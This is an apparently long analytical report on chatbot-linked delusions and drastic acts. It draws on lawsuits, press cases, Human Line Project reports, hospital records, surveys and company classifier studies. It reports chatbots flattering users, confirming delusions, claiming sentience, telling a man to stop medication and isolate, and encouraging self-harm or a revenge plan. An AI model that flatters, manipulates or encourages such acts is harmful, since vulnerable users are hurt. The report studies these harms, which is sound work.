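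In another medical suit, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit in which a man blames his crisis on the chatbot's guidance about his treatment.

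Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, also stopped taking medication, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in June 2025. After a painful breakup, he asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. It told him that he was one of a few souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. When he told it which drugs he took, it instructed him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and see less of other people, and he did all of this. Neither he nor his mother knew of any earlier illness that could have caused a break with reality.

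Torres had asked about a theory, and ChatGPT proposed the changes to his medication and friendships. The case is grade 4, based on quoted messages. When he grew suspicious, the chatbot said it had manipulated him and twelve others. There is no reason to believe this claim more than the earlier messages, since it fitted his new suspicion as well as they had fitted his old one. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

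### A delusion that ended without a drastic action

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lives outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he ate and slept less and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. It urged him to warn the authorities, and he wrote to security agencies in Canada and the United States.

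Brooks had no history of mental illness. He came out of the delusion by describing his discovery to Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. He gave The New York Times the entire log. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, in one of seven suits filed together.

ChatGPT proposed the warnings, so its role is grade 4. But sending an embarrassing letter to a security agency is neither grave nor hard to reverse. Brooks lost three weeks and a lot of trust in his own judgement, but according to the published account, he didn't give up his home or job or hurt anyone. Many delusional spirals probably end this way, and a count of drastic actions should exclude them.

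| Case | What the person did | Chatbot | Grade | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, 2023 | Suicide | Chai | 3 | Company added helpline text |
| Sewell Setzer III, 2024 | Suicide | Character.AI | 3, disputed | Settled, January 2026 |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | Suicide | ChatGPT | 3 | Suit open |
| Eugene Torres, 2025 | Stopped medication, cut off friends | ChatGPT | 4 | Press report |
| Allan Brooks, 2025 | Warned security agencies (not drastic) | ChatGPT | 4 | Sued, November 2025 |
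| Christian Madison, 2025 | Suicide | ChatGPT | 3, possibly 4 | Sued, June 2026 |
| Texas A&M graduate, 2025 | Suicide | ChatGPT | 3 | Family has sued |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 2025 | Killed his mother and himself | ChatGPT | 2 | Sued, December 2025 |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 2025 | Attempted attack, then suicide | Gemini | 4, alleged | Sued, March 2026 |
| Wife of James Gates, 2025 | Alleged poisoning | ChatGPT | 2, possibly 3 | Sued, autumn 2026 |
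| Bowen Wan, 2026 | Stopped epilepsy medication | ChatGPT | 3, possibly 4 | Sued, October 2026 |
| Mathias Habib, 2026 | Suicide | ChatGPT | 2 | Sued, October 2026 |

### How far to trust a complaint

Chat logs are unusually good evidence because they preserve the exact words and their order, often with the time of each message. When a friend urges someone on over the phone, investigators have to rely on what people remember. If a family quotes ChatGPT as calling a death "surrender", the company can check the line against its own records, and a lawyer who invented it would be in serious trouble. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued about context, Adam's history and its terms of use, but did not claim that the messages were fake.

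Complaints quote only excerpts from the chats, which may not be representative. Brooks's log is the exception, because reporters could read all of it. The public knows Soelberg's chats mainly from videos he chose to post, and his mother's estate said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full history. The missing conversations could move his case up the scale, or show that ChatGPT had repeatedly advised him to see a doctor.

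Both sides also have a reason to shape the person's history. Under American product liability law, plaintiffs must show that a defective product caused the harm, so they describe a healthy user who changed after starting to use the chatbot, while the company describes years of earlier trouble. Tech Justice Law says that two other clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, suffered "AI-induced psychosis" and are recovering. That may be true, but the phrase combines a diagnosis with a claim about its cause, and it comes from their lawyers. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a July 2026 suit in which the illness is undisputed. The plaintiff, a Californian with bipolar disorder, says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had brought to it and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

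A trial would test these accounts. According to KQED, many of the California suits are now part of one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, and in early December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. For now, the cases can show that chatbots have written such things to people who then acted, but few can show that the person would have acted differently without those messages.

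### How many cases are public

Dupré counted more than two dozen lawsuits by July 2026 over harm that followed extensive use of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more complaints from two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, one was a proposed class action over children's data, and four came from individuals or their families (Gates, Habib, Hill and Works). Adding those four and the Wan suit to the July figure gives at least 30 private suits against OpenAI over harm to users or the people around them.

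The eight states, along with Florida, which sued in June, mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They cite suicides and violence as examples, so a count of cases should exclude their suits. Several other suits followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone, so one suit does not always mean one case. The same case could also be counted twice if sources give different dates. Bernard and Hendrix date the Gates complaint to 14 October, while Hindustan Times says he sued on 5 November.

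The numbers for other companies are much smaller. Character.AI settled with families in four states. Google faces the Gavalas suit over Gemini and was a party to the Character.AI settlement, and Microsoft is a defendant in the Adams case. ChatGPT's lead over Character.AI is expected because it has far more users, but its lead over Gemini is harder to explain by size. Gemini may be less sycophantic, or people may confide in it less, but lawyers also find it easier to sue a company they have already sued several times. Bernard and Hendrix credit Tech Justice Law and its partners with a dozen complaints against OpenAI before the four in October, so this group accounts for about half of the 30.

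News reports describe more cases than lawsuits do. In November 2025 The New York Times reported identifying nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This is the largest tally by a single newsroom, though the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected many more accounts. The Times's tally covers only ChatGPT and counts crises regardless of what the chatbot proposed. Most of the people in it may never have taken an action that meets the definition of drastic.

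Apart from Chail, there are seven public cases in which a user fairly clearly took a drastic action that the chatbot had encouraged or proposed: the Belgian man, Raine, Torres, Madison, the Texas graduate, Gavalas and Wan. Five are known from legal complaints and two from press reports. The evidence suggests that the chatbot was the source of the act in only two cases, Torres and Gavalas, and the Gavalas evidence is one side's allegation.

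Seven more cases might qualify if the full logs confirm what the families or plaintiffs say. They are Setzer, Gordon, the Gates poisoning, the Californian with bipolar disorder, the Florida pastor, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in May 2025 after ChatGPT encouraged his drug use, and a 24-year-old Canadian woman. Her mother sued in June 2026 over the conversations described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Including Chail, there are eight fairly clear cases of consequential compliance, and at most about 15 if these seven are added. Counting agreement as well would add Soelberg and Habib, and perhaps the man in Maine.

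Five of the seven clear cases date from April to October 2025. This is probably partly because GPT-4o, which was sycophantic, was ChatGPT's main model for the first half of that period, and partly because cases take months to become public. Raine's parents sued four and a half months after his death, Wan's parents took about eight months and Madison's family took a year. Many comparable events from the second half of 2026 would not have reached a court or a newspaper yet.

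## Collected reports, chat logs, patient records and surveys

Lawsuits and news stories reveal cases one at a time, mostly after somebody has died. Support groups, hospitals and pollsters can gather many cases at once, including those of people who lost a job or spent two weeks on a psychiatric ward but never spoke to a lawyer. These collections show more fully what usually happens. Most can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many users the cases were drawn from, and the few rates available differ widely.

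### Reports to the Human Line Project

The Human Line Project, in Montreal, is a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. It collected 237 responses through a form on its website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, then passed them to researchers at King's College London with identifying details removed. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of the responses, leaving out duplicates and those with too little detail. Users themselves submitted 95, and people who knew a user, mostly relatives and partners, submitted the other 90.

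Two clinicians read each report and marked which of several dozen features it described, and a third settled their disagreements. They found clear descriptions of delusions, most often grandiose, in 102 reports. In 47 of these, the person believed that an AI was conscious. Thirty-nine people were hospitalized, 16 of them involuntarily. Thirty-one lost a job, 17 lost a home, 11 divorced and nine were arrested. Five reports described harm to others, three a suicide attempt and four a death by suicide.

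The item closest to consequential compliance is "harm encouraged", meaning harm encouraged by the chatbot. The clinicians marked it in 21 reports, 20 from users and one from somebody else. Most of that gap comes from the form, whose questions for relatives and friends covered how the person's behaviour had changed, whether the person had withdrawn from others and which harms on a checklist had followed, but not what the chatbot said. Many relatives had probably never seen the chats either.

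The single case among the 90 second-hand reports is therefore almost no evidence of how those chatbots behaved. Within this sample, 20 out of 95, or 21%, is a better estimate than 21 out of 185. If the share were the same among the second-hand reports, the total would be about 39 of the 185.

The forms distort other figures too. Isolation appears in 84% of second-hand reports and 31% of first-hand ones, partly because the form asked relatives about it directly. A third of all reports mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the relatives' form did not ask about diagnoses. Among users describing themselves, 55% mentioned one, though only 8% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. These users were also well enough to fill in a form and to see the chatbot as a problem, so people still convinced of a mission are unlikely to be among them.

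Some of the counts depend heavily on who coded the reports. For harm to others, the two clinicians agreed on 93.5% of reports before the third stepped in. But hardly any report describes such harm, so two people marking "not mentioned" nearly every time would agree on about 91% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.27. The clinicians disagreed about roughly 12 reports, and the final count was five. For "harm encouraged", kappa was 0.44, with about 30 disagreements and a final count of 21. Some of these disagreements may be mild, since the clinicians could also mark a feature as "possibly mentioned". They agreed on every report when coding deaths by suicide, and agreement on hospital admissions was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.74.

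Morrin and colleagues describe their work as an early search for warning signs and claim neither a prevalence nor a cause. That is the right way to read it. People came to the form because they believed a chatbot had done harm, nobody checked their accounts, and the group that collected them exists to help people who believe this. (Its chief executive is one of the authors, while two others receive OpenAI funding for separate research.)

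### Nineteen people's chat logs

A form records what people remember and choose to report, whereas Moore and colleagues had the actual chat logs. These contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 chats from the 19 people whose sycophantic chatbots were discussed earlier. Some of these people had answered a recruitment survey, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The two studies may therefore include some of the same people, so their cases can't safely be added together.

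The team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming to be sentient or expressing a wish to die. One of Google's Gemini models then applied the codes to every message. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions by hand and found that it had missed few examples. But a majority of human raters confirmed only about 61% of its positive labels, so the percentages based on those labels are probably somewhat high.

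Two users wrote or received almost half of all the messages, so they strongly affect the pooled figures. This may be why the paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 80% in its text but more than 70% in a chart that averages across participants. The chatbots told users that their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of chatbot messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. When one user cited articles and friends' opinions that contradicted a theory about AI sentience, the chatbot dismissed both and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of the discovery.

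The clinicians who coded the Human Line Project reports found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 49% of the delusional cases. The logs suggest that the true share was a good deal higher and that many people just didn't mention it. But the logs can't show whether validation is more common in delusional chats than in others, because Moore and colleagues kept only logs that contained signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well.

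Their figures on crises come from fewer messages but have more reliable labels, because two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56% of these, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in response to about 10%, or roughly seven messages.

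Violent thoughts appeared in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged them less often, in only 17% of cases. It encouraged the user in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction and a chart, but in 17% according to the text of the results. The lower number may be a mistake, since it matches the share of replies that discouraged violence. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he thought had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her at his side.

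These are percentages of messages, and a few people in prolonged crisis may have written most of them. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, after coming to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. The short summaries of the other logs mention a planned wedding to a chatbot character, an attempt to found a church and a decision to notify space agencies of a discovery. They describe no other act that clearly meets the definition of drastic, although Moore and colleagues say some participants damaged their careers and relationships.

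Chats also tended to run more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already planning a long chat may be more likely to turn romantic, and we can't tell from the logs which explanation is right.

### What psychiatrists wrote down

Patient records have a major advantage over support groups and volunteers because the total number of patients is known. Until recently, hardly any researchers had used them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant articles, but of the seven about AI psychosis, six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on invented cases.

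Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus in Denmark made the first large count. The researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The search, which included misspellings such as "ChatGBT", found 181 notes on 126 patients, the news site PsyPost reports. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients, or about one in 1,400 of those whose records were searched. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients, and others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

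Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, describes the same study as covering 1.5 million people, which would make the harm look almost 30 times rarer, but the university's own figure is the one to use. Reiter gives the search period as September 2022 to June 2025. ChatGPT came out almost three months into that period, and the search ended before many of the cases in the American lawsuits happened.

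The Danish count covers only what staff happened to write down. Østergaard calls it the tip of the iceberg, but also thinks that staff awareness explains part of the rise in such notes over time. Both are plausible, because psychiatrists who have never heard of the problem won't ask about it, and may identify it too readily once they have read about it.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 73 who had a diagnosis of psychosis and a mention of AI in their notes. In 17, the chatbot use was harmless, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. In the remaining 28, chatbot use seemed to have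 made the psychosis worse. That is 0.013% of the mental health patients, or one in 7,700.

The Danish rate is five times higher than the Tennessee rate, but it includes harms other than psychosis. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions gives one in 4,900, within a factor of two of the Tennessee rate. The two rates are fairly close given that the health systems had different patients and search periods, though both searches could have missed most cases for the same reasons.

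Bergson and colleagues' figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's weekly estimates of possible psychosis or mania, though they see the two as converging. OpenAI counted anyone who seemed unwell in a given week, whatever the chatbot had done, while the hospital counted patients over more than three years whose illness a chatbot seemed to have worsened. The hospital's rate of 0.013% also counts only psychotic patients but divides them by all mental health patients, so the share among psychotic patients must be higher.

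Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. In six patients, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among the patients with harmless chatbot use, yet 25 had taken psychiatric medication at some time. Most were therefore people with earlier mental health problems who were becoming psychotic for the first time, and a chatbot's agreement may do the most damage at that stage.

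Individual case reports fit this pattern. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians thought the chatbot had influenced the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, but did not consider it the main cause of the illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in a first psychotic episode who had improved little after six weeks on medication and had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

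Forensic psychiatrists assess people for the courts, a group in which drastic acts are much more common. One in Sacramento told The New York Times of two chatbot-related cases among about 30 people she had evaluated in a year, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health. That share is high, but it comes from one doctor's recollection, and her patients were far from typical.

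### Asking people about their friends

Patient records miss people who never see a psychiatrist. In 2025 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, tried to reach them by asking his readers about people they knew. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports the survey, which 4,156 readers agreed to take without being told the subject. Alexander asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends as close.

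To turn the answers into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader knew about 150 people: 100 friends and 50 relatives and co-workers. The 4,156 readers were therefore reporting on 623,400 people. They described 77 cases, or about one in 8,100, which he rounded to one in 10,000. He treated this as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for only a year or so.

With this method, a few thousand answers cover more than half a million people, but the estimate assumes that each reader keeps track of 150 people. If readers know only 50 people well enough to notice a delusion, the rate triples. Alexander tested this assumption by also asking readers how many people close to them were identical twins or were named Michael. The answers gave 0.3% for twins, against a true figure of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3%. These results are close enough to make a gross error in the 150 unlikely.

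Readers know which of their friends are called Michael, but a friend who is convinced that he has awakened a chatbot may tell nobody, and the survey would then miss him. People with few friends are less likely to be friends with a reader, and isolated people seem to be at particular risk, so this too would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because a reader may remember a strange story about a distant acquaintance and count that person as a close friend in order to report it. Some of the 77 cases may have been more than a year old, since ChatGPT had been available for almost three years.

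Alexander worried a little that readers with overlapping social circles would report the same person twice. This matters less than it seems, because healthy people in those circles are also counted twice.

Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions, and six of those people did not seem psychotic. Of the other 60, 19 were definitely psychotic before they used AI, and another 19 had clear risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen had taken up odd ideas but otherwise lived much as before. Only six had gone from no known risk factor to what sounded like full psychosis, and from these he made a strict estimate of one in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about one in 50,000 to one in 280,000. The descriptions are also second-hand, and a friend may not know about an earlier breakdown.

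Polls that ask people about themselves give much higher figures. Censuswide polled 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK in autumn 2025, and 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those, 11% said it had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, and 9% said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*.

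Taken literally, 11% of 37% is 4% of all adults, or about two million people in the UK. Psychiatric services would have noticed an epidemic of that size. Some respondents probably ticked the box for a passing odd feeling or a bout of anxiety. A few people in any online poll also tick boxes carelessly, and their answers can outnumber the real cases of a rare condition. The same poll found that 20% of these users thought a chatbot had helped them avoid a mental health crisis, and it would be inconsistent to accept the 11% as a measure of harm but reject the 20% as a measure of benefit.

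| Source | What it counts | Cases | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Health UK | People who say a chatbot triggered or worsened psychosis symptoms | About 80 | 2,000 UK adults | 1 in 25 |
| Aarhus University | Any apparent harm to a patient's mental health | 38 | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 1 in 1,400 |
| PsyPost, on the same study | Worsened delusions | 11 | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 1 in 4,900 |
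| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis apparently worsened by chatbot use | 28 | 215,712 mental health patients | 1 in 7,700 |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | Signs of AI psychosis that a friend noticed | 77 | 623,400 people close to readers | 1 in 8,100 |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | Full psychosis with no known risk factor | 6 | 623,400 people close to readers | 1 in 100,000 |

The Tennessee rate and Alexander's loose rate are similar mostly by coincidence. Psychiatric patients are far more likely than a blog reader's friends to become psychotic, so the Tennessee rate should be much higher if the search of patient records found every case. Its similarity to Alexander's rate suggests that many cases are missing from the records. None of these rates is per user, because every denominator includes some people who had never used a chatbot.

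### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project, 86 give the month the harm began, mostly between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point to two changes that April. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and soon acknowledged that the update had made the model too sycophantic. ChatGPT also gained cross-chat memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations.

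The update alone is a weak explanation because OpenAI withdrew it within days. It could have started a spiral in some people that continued after the withdrawal, but it can't directly explain cases that began in August. However, GPT-4o was agreeable both before the update and after its withdrawal.

Memory fits the timing better because it remained in place. Before it was introduced, a new chat usually started more or less afresh, so the user might get a different answer. With memory, a theory about a secret mission could carry over into a later chat about an unrelated subject, such as dinner. Some of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had worked hard to get this effect themselves, using rituals and pasted messages to try to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. Memory partly automated this for everyone, including people who had never asked for it.

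The cluster could also come from how the reports reached the researchers. The form opened in August 2025, after a summer of news stories about chatbot delusions, as families were learning that there was a name for behaviour that had baffled them for months. Someone whose trouble began in May would have found the group quickly, but someone whose trouble began in early 2024 might have recovered or never connected it with a chatbot. Anyone whose trouble began in December had only weeks to report it before the study's data ended on 2 February. The typical report described four months of symptoms, so many of the late cases were probably still developing. A form open for those six months would tend to collect onsets from mid-2025 even if the true rate was flat all year.

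Growth in use must account for some of the rise. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about 40% between the end of March and August 2025. But the number of users kept growing in the autumn, so growth can't explain why reported onsets became less frequent after September.

Dates of onset are also imprecise. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper by Morrin, Østergaard and others, describes users drifting into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A family asked for the month of onset may well give the month they first noticed a problem.

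Other sources also show how strongly awareness affects the number of reported cases. The British charity Mind received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but since that January they have made up nearly 10% of all the concerns it receives. Chatbots were harming some people well before then, so part of the increase must reflect what people had learned to look for. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The model may have contributed, but chatbot use and psychiatrists' interest in it also grew enormously over those two years.

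A good test would compare ChatGPT users with users of other chatbots. If onsets among Gemini and Character.AI users also clustered in mid-2025, OpenAI's changes are unlikely to be the cause. The Human Line Project's reports include only eight people who used Gemini and 15 who used Character.AI, and fewer than half of all reports include a date, so there is too little data for this comparison. GPT-4o and memory probably did contribute, because the mechanism is plausible and can be seen in the logs, but the cluster of dates adds little evidence for this.

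### Is "AI psychosis" an illness?

Counts of AI psychosis depend on what the label covers, and psychiatrists don't agree on whether it describes anything new. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) set out the arguments on both sides in *An Echo Chamber of One*. Those in favour of recognising it as a condition say that a name helps doctors notice it. They also say that agreed criteria would let researchers in different places count the same thing, and let regulators log cases much as they log drug side effects.

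Supporters can also point to the unusual pattern of symptoms in the reported cases, which consist mainly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered speech common in schizophrenia. A person with schizophrenia may feel that an outside force is controlling their thoughts against their will, whereas some of these users gladly let the chatbot make their decisions. That willingness is the feature most relevant to whether people act on what a chatbot tells them.

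However, existing diagnoses may already cover these cases. A doctor can diagnose a brief psychotic disorder and note heavy chatbot use as a contributing factor, as with lost sleep or cannabis. People also already use the term "AI psychosis" for mania and emotional dependence. The term implies a cause that nobody has established, so Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis". They also warn that a famous label can shape the illness it describes, since people may interpret their own experiences through something they read online or heard from a chatbot.

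Most specialists surveyed in early 2026 opposed a separate diagnosis for AI psychosis but took the underlying concerns seriously, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. The 97 responses came from members of a society devoted to digital psychiatry, not from the profession as a whole. Their position seems sensible on present evidence, because three patients in Tennessee who had apparently been healthy beforehand are too few to establish a new disease, and doctors can ask about chatbot use without a new diagnosis.

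The argument matters less than it may seem for estimating how often people take drastic action, because even a perfect count of AI psychosis would not measure that. It would miss the Seattle woman who stopped her epilepsy medication, though it might well include the Canadian recruiter who thought he had discovered a new mathematics.

### From delusions to drastic acts

Almost every number in these collections counts people who were deluded, distressed or ill. The Human Line Project's reports come closest to counting drastic actions, but their categories mix what people did with what happened to them. Job loss covers both resigning to pursue a revelation and being dismissed for missing work, though only resigning is a drastic action. Divorce is also ambiguous, since the other spouse may have left. None of the published categories covers stopping medication.

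Suicide, self-harm and violence are clearer cases. The four deaths, three suicide attempts, four reports of self-harm and five of harm to others involve at most 16 of the 185 people, and fewer if some appear under more than one heading. The chatbot did not necessarily encourage each of these acts, and users marked "harm encouraged" did not necessarily do what it encouraged. Even among people who sought out a support group because they believed a chatbot had hurt them, about a fifth reported that it had encouraged harm, and the share who then did something drastic because of it was probably smaller.

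The hospital studies can't show how often patients act at a chatbot's urging. A psychiatrist may note that a patient talked to ChatGPT and grew more paranoid, but seldom notes whether the chatbot proposed any action or whether the patient took it. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that doctors take a "technological history" from patients with new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, including whether a chatbot's answers have influenced any important decision. If hospitals asked that question and recorded the answers in a standard form, researchers could later search the records and count consequential compliance directly.

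## What AI companies measure in live conversations

AI companies hold all their users' conversations, whereas hospitals see only the users who fall ill and support groups only those who ask for help. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run classifiers, programs that label text, over huge numbers of ordinary chats. OpenAI estimated how many users seemed to be in trouble, regardless of what ChatGPT had told them. Anthropic looked for conversations in which Claude seemed to have led someone into a false belief or an act they regretted. This is closer to a count of drastic actions, which neither company made.

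### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI distinguishes this attachment from healthy use by looking for harm to the person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

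Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to nearly 3 million, if they barely overlap.

All three figures describe the state a user seemed to be in. They don't show what ChatGPT replied, whether the reply made any difference or what the person did next. If a woman tells ChatGPT she wants to die and it persuades her to phone her sister, she counts towards the 0.15%, just as Adam Raine would have.

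### Counting something rare with an imperfect detector

OpenAI warns in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms for its detector to catch a useful share of the real cases. When a condition is rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week, and 100 of them (0.01%) show signs of psychosis. The company's detector catches 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and clears 99.95% of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 90 of the 100, along with 0.05% of the other 999,900, or about 500 people who show no such signs. With 590 flags, the company reports that 0.059% of its users show signs of psychosis. Only about 15% of those flags are real, and the reported share is almost six times the true one.

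The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the true share of users from the share flagged. If *f* is the share flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the true share is (*f* − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* + *c* − 1). If OpenAI's 0.07% is the flagged share and the sensitivity is still 90%, a specificity of 99.99% gives a true share of 0.067%, close to the published figure. At 99.95% the true share falls to 0.022%, and at 99.93% it is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

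OpenAI may have corrected for this, perhaps by having people check a sample of the flags, but it published neither the detector's error rates nor any correction. The 0.07% figure could also be too low. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is a spy will not confide in it, and a detector that caught only 45% of real cases, with no false alarms, would report 0.07% when the true share was 0.16%. OpenAI called the numbers an initial analysis that might change materially. The 0.07% is best read as an order of magnitude, and it could be several times too high.

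### The claimed improvement in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI published these estimates when it announced an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It said the update had cut undesired responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. A response is undesired if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. Under those guidelines, the model should, among other things, support people's relationships outside the chat and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

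The company measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often the new model fell short in live traffic, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with GPT-4o by rating about 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. It also ran automated tests on the new and previous versions of GPT-5, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

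| Area | Cut in undesired responses, live traffic | Cut in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Automated test: share of responses that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians found the smallest improvements in all three areas, even though they were comparing the new model with the sycophantic GPT-4o. They rated different conversations, so the results don't contradict each other. But their ratings depend least on OpenAI's own software, and they found a reduction of roughly half, well below the headline figure. Their ratings are also noisy. Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, while two people guessing at random would agree half the time.

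A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many bad answers remain. A 65% reduction could mean going from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rate for live traffic. Outsiders can't infer that rate from the test scores, because the company chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. If they had the starting rate, they could have estimated how many people with suicidal thoughts received a poor answer in a given week, which is much closer to a measure of harm than the number of people who had such thoughts.

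OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat into a later one, so that ChatGPT can treat an innocent-looking request as a possible risk if the user spoke of suicide the day before. In internal tests of hard cases spread over several chats, the rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In single long conversations, the rate improved by 50% and 16%, respectively.

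Neither post updates the estimates of how many users are in trouble. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October. As the headline suggests, a safeguard can do well in a company's tests and still fail when a family needs it.

### How Anthropic sorted 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to users during a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for three kinds of distortion, which the paper illustrates with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the chatbot leads her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. In value judgement distortion, it pressures her into ranking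 the local economy above a forest she cares about. In action distortion, she knows the facts and her own position, but submits a public comment that the chatbot wrote and that doesn't reflect that position.

It is seldom clear from a transcript what someone values, so the team mostly measured the potential for distortion. This potential exists if, for example, Claude confirms doubtful beliefs or the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions. Actualized distortion requires some sign in the conversation that the user adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Such signs could include telling Claude "you've opened my eyes" about a conspiracy or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

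The sorting had four steps:

1. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for all three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make matters worse: treating the AI as an authority, attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it checked for signs of actualized distortion.
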